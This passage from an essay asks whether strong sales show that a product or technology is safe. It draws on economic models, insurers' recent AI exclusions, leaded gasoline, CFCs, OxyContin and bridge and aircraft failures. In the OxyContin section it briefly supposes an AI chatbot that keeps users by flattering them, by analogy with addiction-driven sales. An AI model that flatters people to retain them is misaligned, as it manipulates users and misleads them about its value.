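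The theory also gives some reason to trust successful companies. A firm that cheats loses the benefit of the money it has spent on its brand, and a smaller markup is enough to keep a firm honest if it expects its sales to grow. A fast-growing company with a famous name therefore has good reason not to cheat its customers in ways they would soon notice. But the model assumes that the firm knows how good its product is. Fear of losing customers might lead a company to look harder for hazards, but the company still can't fix those it hasn't found.

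Dulleck and colleagues tested the effects of reputation and competition in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller could tell which. A seller could supply the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one, charge the higher price, and leave the problem unsolved.

| Rules of the market | Buyers who traded | Buyers who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one | Share of the possible gains achieved |
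|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Buyers can recognize sellers and choose among them | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Sellers must supply a sufficient treatment | 82% | Ruled out | 84% |

Competition and reputation together nearly doubled the number of buyers who traded, mostly because prices fell, but treatment did not improve. It appeared to get worse, though the change was not statistically significant. Liability raised trade by almost as much and also raised what people gained from it. Someone who looked only at sales would have found it hard to distinguish the market with liability from the one with competition and reputation.

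Buyers in this experiment could remember only their own dealings with a seller, and public reviews might have made reputation more powerful. Dulleck and colleagues also point to earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, in which both reputation and competition had large benefits. Buyers in those experiments always found out if they had been cheated, whereas sellers of credence goods could often cheat undetected. So the theory seems right that repeat business improves the qualities buyers can see, and that sales are much weaker evidence about other qualities.

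### When the harm is larger than the firm

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers don't notice or don't suffer, but only up to what the company owns. Steven Shavell, a law professor and economist, analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, since they lose everything either way.

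Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, and its plant has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A $1 million safety system would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $5 million. But the company can lose at most $100 million, so the system would reduce its own expected losses by only $500,000. The company is better off without the system, and in 99 cases out of 100 its accounts will look $1 million better than those of an otherwise identical competitor that bought it.

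According to Shavell, a company that will not have to pay for all the harm it causes takes too little care, and it may also enter a business that it would otherwise avoid. A negligence rule reduces the first problem because a company that took proper care is not liable, which gives it more to gain from being careful. But courts have to know what proper care is, which is difficult for a new technology.

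Commercial success can make a company more careful. In Shavell's model, when companies must pay for all the harm they cause, those with more assets take more care because they have more to lose. But scaling can increase the possible harm faster than the assets. If the company above doubles its assets to $200 million while its worst possible accident grows to $10 billion, it can pay for only 2% of the harm instead of 10%. Its revenue will have grown, but its financial incentive to prevent the accident will have shrunk relative to the damage.

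### Copying a good record

Even without a limit on liability, a company can earn steady profits for years by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how easily an investment manager with no skill can do this. In its example, a man named Oz starts a hedge fund (a lightly regulated pool of investors' money) with $100 million and promises to beat government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least 10 percentage points a year.

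Oz sells contracts that each pay the holder $1 million if some event happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The event has a 10% chance, so each contract sells for $100,000. Oz starts with $100 million and wants enough money to pay every holder. If he sells *c* contracts, he has 100 + 0.1*c* million dollars and could owe *c* million. The two amounts are equal at about 111 contracts, so he sells that many and puts the $111 million into government bonds.

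In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen. Oz keeps the money from the contracts, and with interest the fund is worth about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. In the tenth, he pays out $111 million, which leaves his investors with about $4.5 million. The average return is about 4.4%, hardly better than the bonds alone.

Oz charges 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above the bonds. After fees, his investors' money grows by 11.2% in every year without a crash. The chance of getting through five years without a crash is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over that time. If the fund crashes, he can start another under a different name.

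Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill has some chance of matching any record. If a skilled manager beats the benchmark by a fraction α every year for *T* years, an unskilled one can produce the same returns with probability (1 + α)⁻ᵀ. The last column of the table below uses the likelihood ratio to update even prior odds that the manager is skilled, assuming that a skilled manager always achieves the return.

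| Return above the benchmark each year | Chance that a faker survives 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Even odds of skill after 20 good years become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% | 55% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 64% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 73% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 87% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% | 97% |

Beating the market by 3% for twenty years should raise an investor's confidence that a manager is skilled only from 50% to 64%, even though that record would make most managers famous. More frequent reports don't help, since a manager who is faking skill is just as likely to survive ten years of daily reports as ten years of annual ones. Making managers invest in their own funds doesn't solve the problem either. Large enough fines for losses would deter the fakers, but they would also deter skilled managers, who would have to set aside a deposit that they could have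 invested more profitably.

Foster and Young point out that a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes in their own skill has the same reason to take these risks as a dishonest one, and investors lose just as much. This makes the result relevant to a company that skips maintenance or safety testing in good faith. Such a company saves a predictable amount every year, grows faster than its rivals, and has a small chance each year of a disaster that would wipe out the gains.

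The theorem itself doesn't apply to technology, because it relies on financial markets in which Oz can sell a bet with whatever odds he likes. An engineer can't usually choose the chance of disaster so precisely, and an inspector may be able to find the weakness by taking the product apart. Foster and Young compare hedge funds to a car market in which every engine is locked in a black box and anyone can build a car that runs beautifully for a while and then breaks down completely. They suggest more transparency as a remedy. This remedy applies to technology too, because an inspector who can see how a product works doesn't have to rely on its sales.

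### Insurance as a second opinion

An insurer seems a better judge of safety than a buyer, because it pays when a rare disaster happens, can compare many customers, and employs experts to estimate risks. If it offers a company plenty of liability cover at a low price, it is betting its own money that the company won't cause much harm.

Insurance premiums have weaknesses as a signal of safety too. A company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses they would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve safety only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise it can make customers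 less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm they cause. Policies also cover losses only up to a limit, so the premium contains no information about losses above it.

Nuclear power shows how a cap on liability can limit what revenue reveals about safety. In the 1950s, American insurers formed pools to cover reactor operators, but would provide only $60 million of liability cover per plant. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without more protection, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Utilities later ordered many reactors, but those orders aren't evidence of what they thought about accidents costing more than the cap, because they wouldn't have had to pay the excess.

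Insurers have recently become wary of AI as well. For years they covered losses involving AI under ordinary business policies because the wording didn't exclude them. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for much of the US market, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI, effective January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the broadest form, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.

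Insurers moved quickly to exclude AI from their policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage counted state filings for these exclusions and found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. The insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion that it labeled "absolute", though the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks existing cyber or property policies may still cover some losses involving AI.

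Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies. S&P Global interviewed the head of Testudo, a startup that wants to insure AI risks while the market is young.

Insurers may be excluding AI because they lack the data to set a price, not because they have judged it dangerous. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that about twenty years ago they excluded hacking and data breaches from standard policies and then sold separate cyber insurance. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but it fits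 the history of cyber insurance. It also fits the nuclear case, since the first full-scale American nuclear power station didn't start up until three months after Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act.

This objection is largely right. If insurers tend to exclude any new technology until they have enough claims to study, they would exclude a safe one almost as often as a dangerous one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The exclusions also mostly apply to businesses that use AI, such as a contractor who prepares an estimate with it, so they are weak evidence about whether a developer can safely build a larger model.

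Insurers also have reason for caution because one AI fault can cause many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves an entire production run of defective goods, turning what would have been one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims. An insurer can cover a thousand independent accidents by charging each customer a little more than the average loss. If all thousand are likely to happen together, it needs enough money to pay them all at once, even if it knows the average perfectly. More data would make that risk easier to price but wouldn't remove it.

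The missing-data explanation also weakens the claim that AI's sales prove its safety. Lyons describes a technology that is used in nearly every part of commercial life but still has little loss history for insurers to work with. If wide use had already shown that AI was safe, insurers could have used that evidence to set a price. Their behavior over the next few years should be more informative than the exclusions. Generous cover at falling prices, from insurers that have inspected the systems and paid some claims, would be good evidence that the insured harms are rare. Missing data would no longer be a good explanation if insurers had years of claims data and still refused to sell cover.

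## Products that sold for decades before their harm was accepted

Leaded gasoline, chlorofluorocarbons and the painkiller OxyContin all sold extremely well, and each did what its buyers wanted. Each also did serious, widespread harm, but buyers didn't reveal it by abandoning the product, because at least one of the four conditions that make sales informative was missing. These products are famous because of the harm they did, so they can show how inferring safety from sales fails, but not how often it does.

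### Leaded gasoline

Early car engines tended to knock, meaning some of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment and wasted power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking. They already knew of other additives that worked, including ethyl alcohol, but a penny's worth of lead would treat a gallon (Kovarik, 2005, *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*). Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that the company could capture 20% of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year. Sales began in February 1923.

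Several scientists warned the company before then. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for many years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously, although nobody had yet collected experimental data.

In October 1924, workers who made the lead additive for gasoline at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. At a press conference, Thomas Midgley, who had developed the additive, poured a clear liquid over his hands and breathed its fumes for a minute. He told reporters that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over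 a year, and that "no ill effects thus far have been reported." Leaded gasoline had been on sale for 21 months, and lead can take years to cause noticeable harm.

The manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference for later that month. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April warning by Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

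Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the manufacturers, said the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show that it was an actual danger to the public, but that nobody should discard such a valuable product on the basis of opinion. This became known as the Kehoe rule. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) points out that the rule suited the company whether or not the fuel was harmful. If it was harmless, continuing to sell it would look wise, and if it was harmful, proof would take a long time and the public would bear the risk until then.

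The Kehoe rule had some merit. Leaded gasoline made engines more efficient, and its critics had little data on what it did to the public. If a government banned every product that someone suspected of causing harm, it would ban many harmless ones. But the rule can protect people only if someone who doesn't depend on the seller for money looks for the harm, using methods that could find it.

The Surgeon General's committee did study leaded gasoline once, and wrote that the "crucial test" had to come from actual experience with the fuel (U.S. Public Health Service, 1926). Investigators examined 252 men in Ohio. Some drove or serviced cars that ran on leaded gasoline, others did the same work with ordinary gasoline, and a third group worked in factories with a known lead hazard. The examining doctors didn't know which group each man belonged to. After about two years of exposure, none of the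 drivers or garage workers had clear signs of lead poisoning. However, garage workers who handled leaded fuel had somewhat more lead in their feces, and more of them had the abnormal blood cells that can indicate lead absorption. The committee concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time.

The committee worked carefully but studied only adult men, and much of the worst harm turned out to be to children's brains. It would have found no clear poisoning if the fuel was harmless, and most likely also if the fuel was going to damage children slowly over decades, so the likelihood ratio of that finding was close to 1.

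The committee warned that widespread use of leaded gasoline might create conditions "very different from those studied by us" and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". But the Public Health Service refused to fund further study and, on Kehoe's advice, left the research to the industry. Kehoe's own laboratory, which the lead industry built and equipped, dominated the subject for the next four decades.

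Sales of tetraethyl lead resumed in 1926. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) includes the Ethyl Corporation's figures for the growth in sales. The figures for total use before 1945 include exports.

| Year | Tetraethyl lead used in motor gasoline (million pounds) | Average amount in US motor gasoline (milliliters per gallon) |
|---|---|---|
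| 1926 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 1936 | 45.2 | 0.62 |
| 1946 | 134.8 | 1.25 |
| 1956 | 451 | 2.32 |

Manufacturers sold only about a million pounds of the lead additive in 1924 and 1925 combined. By 1956, Americans were burning about 450 times that much in a single year. Leaded gasoline had scaled in two ways, with far more people using it and far more lead in the average gallon.

In 1958 Ethyl asked the government whether it could raise the maximum from about 3 milliliters per gallon to 4. Kehoe now used the growth in sales as part of the argument for safety. He told a new committee that annual use had grown from a few hundred thousand pounds to about 400 million, but that the past eleven years had brought no sign of a measurable increase in the lead in an average American's blood.

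The committee found it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. Without measurements from that time, it could not tell how much more lead Americans' bodies now held. Although it noted that some authorities thought people were close to the limit of what they could tolerate, it concluded that the available data didn't indicate a significant increase in the hazard to the public. By September 1959, Ethyl Corporation (1959) had told its customers that they could use the higher concentration.

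Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, came to study lead pollution by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to estimate the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he developed much cleaner methods. Using them, he also found that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. Patterson estimated that preindustrial air had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, while city air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram, at least 2,000 times as much. According to Caltech's *Getting Lead Out*, he estimated that Americans' bodies contained up to 100 times as much lead as those of their preindustrial ancestors.

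Decades of use had seemed reassuring because the commercial success of leaded gasoline made its harm harder to find. Researchers usually detect a slow harm by comparing people who used a product with people who didn't, but by the time anyone looked properly, almost everyone in the country had been exposed. Kehoe had found lead in nearly everyone and concluded that some lead was natural, without an unexposed group to compare them with.

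Kehoe told a Senate hearing in 1966 that there was no reasonable basis for anxiety about lead in the air. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those whose teeth contained more lead did worse at school. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in gasoline in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm, the opposite of Kehoe's rule. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet new pollution limits.

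Kovarik reports that American gasoline contained 98% less lead in 1986 than in 1970, and that the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Buyers contributed little to these declines. In 1985, ten years after unleaded pumps began to appear across the country, 40% of the gasoline sold was still leaded.

The gasoline Americans used in 1970 contained nearly a kilogram of lead per person, calculated from the consumption figures in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths worldwide to leaded fuel, along with lower intelligence in children and heart and kidney disease in adults. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points because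 of it, or about 2.6 points each.

The harm from leaded gasoline was slow, fell mostly on people other than the buyers, and was impossible to trace to any particular tank of fuel. Drivers could tell that the fuel stopped their engines from knocking, but they could not learn from this how much lead was in a neighbor's child.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley's next great success was much safer for its users. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on toxic gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, some of which were also flammable. A leak in a kitchen could kill a family. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found that a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, could replace them. It was so stable that it reacted with almost nothing, and it was barely toxic and not flammable. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated the last two properties to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle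 with it.

This demonstration was fair, unlike his performance with tetraethyl lead. Over the next four decades, people used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and the gases proved far less dangerous to them than the old refrigerants. By 1974 manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. These sales were good evidence that CFCs didn't poison or burn their users, who would have noticed such harm quickly, known the cause and been able to buy something else.

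The harm came from the same stability that protected users. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland (1974) asked what eventually happens to a gas that almost nothing breaks down. They calculated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split the molecules and release chlorine atoms, which then react with ozone:

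Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

People could not have learned from using refrigerators that the CFCs in them damage the ozone layer. The world had about four billion people in 1974, so the average buyer bore roughly one four-billionth of the damage from their own refrigerator. The damage also lagged far behind sales. If a gas lasts 100 years on average and people release the same amount every year, the atmosphere will contain only about 10% of the eventual amount after 10 years, and 33% after 40. Molina and Rowland expected CFC concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level.

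The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had firmly linked an observed loss of ozone to the gases. Manufacturers objected that the danger was only a theory. DuPont, the largest of them and an early producer of tetraethyl lead, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs threatened health. Kehoe had made much the same offer fifty years earlier.

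In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. Models based on the 1974 theory that CFCs deplete ozone had predicted a slow, modest global loss and no hole over the South Pole. Scientists soon found that reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds convert chlorine from CFCs into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring.

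In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Its promise worked out better than Ethyl's, probably because many ozone scientists worked for universities and governments, and because DuPont expected to sell the replacements. A United Nations assessment published in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

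### OxyContin

The harm OxyContin caused increased its sales. Purdue Pharma launched this opioid painkiller in January 1996. Each pill held enough oxycodone for 12 hours of pain relief, so patients needed fewer doses. However, *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* explains that anyone who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once.

Purdue expected to sell about $350 million of OxyContin in the first five years. Sales came to nearly $2 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Painkiller's Sales Far Exceeded Levels Anticipated By Maker* (2002), and revenue in 2000 was eight times the forecast. The US General Accounting Office later reported that annual sales rose from about $45 million in 1996 to nearly $1 billion in 2000 and more than $1.5 billion in 2002.

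Some of this growth came from aggressive marketing, and some from patients in severe pain who got real relief. Repeat purchases are usually a good sign that customers are satisfied, but they can also be a sign of addiction. Suppose 1,000 people start taking a painkiller every month and each needs it for three months. At any time, 3,000 people will be taking it. If instead one patient in ten becomes dependent and takes it for five years, the number of users eventually rises to 8,700, of whom 6,000 are dependent, and sales almost triple entirely because of that dependence.

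The likelihood ratio can then fall below 1. If a painkiller has a 20% chance of becoming a bestseller when it is not very addictive and a 40% chance when it is, learning that it is a bestseller halves the odds that it is the safer kind. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the drug was safe should lower it to 33%. An AI chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them could produce the same pattern.

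Court documents suggest that Purdue closely tracked how long patients stayed on its drugs and at what strength. According to PBS's *Purdue Pharma family sought to profit off opioid crisis, filing alleges*, the Sackler family, who owned the company, received a report in 2012 that discount cards led 60% more patients to stay on OxyContin for over three months. In 2008, Richard Sackler had told managers to measure performance by the strength of prescriptions, "giving higher measures to higher strengths." Massachusetts accused the company of deceiving doctors and patients to get more people onto its drugs, at higher doses and for longer.

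Purdue Pharma (2019) replied that the complaint left out key facts. It said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had continued to find its opioids safe and effective for their intended use, and that the company had spent more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on a version that was harder to abuse, which the FDA approved in 2010. A patient who keeps taking a painkiller may still be in pain, so revenue can't show whether patients need the drug or have become addicted to it.

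Differences between states provide better evidence. When OxyContin went on sale, a few states required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms so that officials could monitor them. Purdue's research had found that doctors disliked the forms and worried about government oversight. The economist Abby Alpert and colleagues found that in the years after the launch, the supply of OxyContin in those states was about half that in other states, and that overdose deaths then grew much more slowly there. Deaths grew faster where sales were higher, the opposite of what we would expect if high sales were a sign of safety.

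Opioid overdose deaths in the United States rose from 8,050 in 1999 to more than 80,000 in 2022, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. Most of the recent deaths involved heroin or illegally made drugs such as fentanyl, so the totals don't measure the effect of OxyContin alone. However, the growth in opioid prescriptions created the conditions for the epidemic.

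OxyContin met some of the conditions that the other two products did not. Patients themselves bore much of the harm, often within months. But a dependent patient cannot easily switch to something else, because stopping causes withdrawal and another dose relieves it. Withdrawal can also feel like the original pain coming back, so patient and doctor may conclude the patient needs more of the drug.

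### The warnings that people ignored

One objection to using these histories is that people already had good evidence of danger from other sources. If so, their mistake was ignoring that evidence, and sales had little to do with it.

The objection is strongest for OxyContin, because doctors had known for generations, without needing sales figures, that opioids are addictive. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Lingering Pain*, Art Van Zee, a doctor who saw addiction spread through the region where he worked, began a petition in 2001 asking the FDA to take the drug off the market. The FDA strengthened the drug's warnings that year, and in 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Purdue defended itself mainly by citing the FDA's decisions, not its revenue. Sales gave the company a reason to resist the warnings more than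 they persuaded anyone that the warnings were wrong.

The objection that the fault lay in neglecting other evidence is only half right for leaded gasoline, because the fuel's misleading track record was one of the main reasons that evidence was neglected. There were many warnings, starting before the fuel went on sale, and Henderson's was remarkably accurate. But the fuel's defenders answered them with its track record. Midgley cited the 10,000 filling stations in 1924, the Surgeon General's committee treated practical experience as the crucial test in 1926, and Kehoe pointed to decades of rising use in 1959. Profits from the fuel also paid for the laboratory that produced most of the evidence.

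For more than forty years after CFCs went on sale, there was almost no evidence that they were harmful. James Lovelock, who first detected them throughout the open atmosphere, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer the following year. Before then, a buyer, manufacturer or regulator could have examined every complaint and accident report and still concluded that CFCs were among the safest industrial chemicals ever made. Someone had to ask where the gas went after it leaked to find the danger, and customers had no reason to ask that question about chemistry.

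## Engineering designs that failed when they were made larger

Refrigerators that used CFCs threatened the ozone layer from the start, although nobody knew. Other products are safe at first and become dangerous only when engineers build them larger or run them harder. Even a complete and accurate record of the smaller version can then mislead people about the larger one.

The simplest reason a design fails when made larger is geometry. If a builder makes a stone column *k* times larger in every direction, its weight grows by k³ but the area of its base grows only by k², so the pressure on the base grows by *k*. A column that uses 2% of its strength to hold itself up will use 20% at ten times the size, and will crush itself at fifty times. Someone who had built only small columns could safely have ignored their weight. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, notes that Galileo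 wrote about large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously after builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that worked.

Designers may also respond to success by reducing the margin that protects against effects they haven't thought of. For example, engineers might build the first of four generations of a bridge to carry three times the expected load. Because it stands, they make each new generation larger and use less steel for its size, while an effect they left out of their calculations grows with the size of the bridge.

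| Generation | Strength, as a multiple of the expected load | Extra load from the ignored effect | Share of strength in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 10% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 20% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 35% | 68% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 60% | 107% |

A count of collapses would have given no warning of the disaster, because the three earlier bridges stood, but measuring the strain in each bridge would have given two generations of warning.

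### Bridges and the thirty-year pattern

According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, examined 143 accidents and in 1977 described a series in which a well-established type of bridge turned out to have a hidden weakness.

| Year | Bridge | Years since the last | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | | Cast-iron beams buckled sideways |
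| 1879 | Tay, Britain | 32 | Wind, which the designer had underestimated |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | 28 | Compressed steel members buckled during construction |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | 33 | Wind made the deck twist |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 30 | Thin steel plates buckled during construction |

Sibly and Walker blamed the bridge failures on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour." In each type of bridge, a factor that had mattered little in the early examples became decisive as the bridges grew. By then, engineers had forgotten the assumptions behind their design methods, so they didn't know where the methods stopped working.

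The Dee Bridge is the clearest case of people inferring safety from success. Henry Petroski, an engineering professor who popularized the work of Sibly and Walker, described it in American Scientist (2004). Builders rarely cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so for longer spans they joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties for reserve strength. The Dee Bridge extended this method to nearly 100 feet. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked the design and came close to admitting that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. It fell the next year. The ties had actually increased the compression and bending in the beams.

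The Quebec Bridge's designers wanted its 1,800-foot span to be the longest cantilever span in the world. They had lengthened it from 1,600 feet without properly recalculating the weight, and the bridge collapsed during construction, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

The Tay Bridge fits the theory less well. None of its spans was longer than engineers had built before, and the head of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained." The 1970 collapses don't fit the theory's claim about forgetting. Firth, in *Learning from history*, notes that steel box girders were still a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so engineers had hardly had a generation to forget its limits.

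The regular timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sibly and Walker chose these collapses from a list of 143 accidents, and there are many ways to find a pattern in a list that long. If such failures happened at random, about once every 31 years, the chance that all four gaps would be between 25 and 35 years is only about one in 4,000, but that figure doesn't account for how the collapses were chosen. Sibly and Walker themselves offered the timing as "a point for discussion" more than as a serious observation.

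The pattern has not predicted much since. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, Petroski forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to towers, would fail catastrophically in or around 2000, but none did. He later considered other bridges as substitutes, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. In 2004 he argued that two new footbridges in Paris and London had fulfilled it, although they had only swayed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the year "might still be in the range." He later excluded that bridge because its connecting plates were simply too thin, and named cable-stayed bridges as the most likely to fail around 2030.

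So the thirty-year cycle is too weak as evidence to predict when anything will fail. Sibly and Walker's account of the mechanism is much better supported, because engineers can check it against the physics of each bridge. For example, people push slightly from side to side as they walk, and designers had safely ignored this force for centuries. But the Paris and London footbridges were long and light enough to sway at about the rhythm of walking. Once they began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the bridges move more. Tests in London showed that one span stayed almost still until about 160 people were walking on it, and then began to sway strongly, so a trial with 100 people would not have revealed the problem. Engineers tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing before it opened, and it still swayed on opening day.

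### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of 42 miles per hour. It was the third-longest suspension bridge in the world but carried only two lanes of traffic, so its designer, Leon Moisseiff, could make it extremely slim.

The main span of Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had opened in 1931. Its deck was about as deep relative to its length as the New York deck, which may have been reassuring, but it weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 in New York. A heavy deck is much harder for the wind to move, so the New York bridge's success was poor evidence that Moisseiff's lighter deck would be stable.

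Moisseiff and his contemporaries treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push, which the bridge was strong enough to resist. But when the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it so that the wind pushed it further in the direction it was already turning. Each swing gained energy from the wind and lost some to friction. Suppose friction shrinks each swing by 4%. If the wind adds 3%, the motion dies away. If it adds 5%, each swing is about 1% larger than the last, and the motion doubles every 70 swings. At the 12 or so twists a minute observers recorded at Tacoma, that would take about six minutes. A small change in wind speed or deck weight can therefore make a harmless wobble grow until the bridge collapses.

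Earlier engineers knew that wind could do this kind of damage. Storms had destroyed several suspension bridges since 1818, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables. The long run of stable bridges that followed convinced later designers that they no longer needed to worry about wind-driven motion, and they began to leave out the trusses and cables that had kept those bridges stable.

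There had also been recent warnings, including what Brady describes as small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive ones in the Thousand Islands Bridge. The investigators still concluded that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of his day. That practice would have satisfied people who judged suspension bridges by whether they stood, but measuring how much the bridges moved would have shown a problem getting worse. The replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

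### The Comet and Ariane 5

The de Havilland Comet began the world's first commercial jet service in May 1952, between London and Johannesburg. It was much faster than propeller aircraft, and Pan American ordered a larger version that October. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline operating it grounded its Comets, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

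The Comet flew so high that its cabin had to hold roughly twice the pressure difference of earlier airliners. Every flight stretched and released the metal, which can make small cracks grow until the metal breaks, a process called fatigue. If the number of flights a part survives falls with the fifth power of the stress, a plausible figure for aluminum, then doubling the stress shortens its life by a factor of 32, for example from 50,000 flights to about 1,600.

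In De Havilland's 1953 fatigue test, a section of the Comet's cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, but the first Comet to break up had made only about 1,290 pressurized flights. The company had previously used the same section to show that the cabin could hold twice its normal pressure. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was highest. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal compressed those corners, which made cracks grow more slowly in the later test. The Comets that carried passengers never had this unintended protection. When investigators repeatedly pressurized the cabin of one of them in a water tank, it failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

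More sales would not have solved this problem quickly, because cracks grow separately in each aircraft. A hundred Comets that had each made 100 flights would have provided no evidence about whether a Comet would be safe on its thousandth flight.

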